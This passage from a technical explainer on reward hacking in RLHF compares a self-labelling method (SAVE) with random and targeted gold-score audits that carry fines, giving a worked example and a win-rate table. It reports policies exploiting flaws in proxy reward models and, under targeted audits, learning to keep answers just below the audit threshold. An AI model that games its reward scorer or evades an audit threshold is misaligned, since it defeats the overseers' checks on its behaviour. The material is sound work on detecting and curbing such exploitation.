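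These gains are modest, and the method has an obvious weakness because its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the answer that scored 2.2 did so because of a confidently stated, made-up claim, SAVE would label it good and reward such claims even more. The researchers argue that the policy acts as an opponent that finds the reward model's weaknesses. It may well find them, but nothing in the update corrects a mistakenly high score. SAVE can plausibly make a mostly correct scorer more consistent on new answers, but it is less likely to correct an error like those of the Qwen and Llama reward models above.

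A live self-judge needs no new labels either, but its judging can drift as the policy trains.

### Checking a sample of answers

A developer can also keep the scorer frozen and let a more trusted source check some of the answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues tested such audits with their Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. Most answers received the ordinary proxy reward. With probability $p$, an answer instead received

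$$R = g - F \max(0,\; s - g - \tau)$$

where $s$ is the proxy score, $g$ is the gold score and $F$ sets the size of the fine. The tolerance $\tau$ is large enough that 90% of the starting policy's answers would escape a fine. The researchers kept $p \times F$ at 1, so rarer audits carried heavier fines.

Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1.0. The proxy overrates the answer by 1.5, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. If 20% of answers are audited with $F = 5$, this answer gets a reward of −2.0 when it is audited. If 2% are audited with $F = 50$, it gets −24.5. The expected fine is 0.5 in both cases.

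After 600 steps, two judge models from another family compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's.

| Audits | Size of fine ($F$) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| Answers on which two reward models disagree | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Most of that improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. One reason is that rare, very large penalties make training unstable, because a few penalised answers dominate an update.

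Auditing 2% of answers cut the unconfirmed share of the reward from 0.41 to 0.20 but hardly improved the win rate, so less exploitation doesn't automatically mean better answers. Auditing 5% gained 4.2 points with the fine and 1.4 without it. The fine therefore seems to matter more than the extra gold scores, though the researchers ran this control only at 5%.

The audits aimed at disagreements gave the best result, but they also checked more answers. They selected answers where the gap between the Qwen score and a Llama reward model's score exceeded a threshold, one that would have selected 5% of the starting policy's answers. As the policy changed, the share of answers audited rose to 8.2%. Random selection was just as effective per audit, and its cost stayed predictable.

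The policy can also learn a fixed threshold. Under the targeted audits, about 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. Random audits produced almost no such excess, but the difference is uncertain (interval −0.2 to 7.6 points).

Two common remedies did worse than no audits. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%. Randomly auditing 5% of answers took about 15,000 gold scores in this run. A larger model supplied those scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well audits work when the trusted source is a person who makes mistakes.
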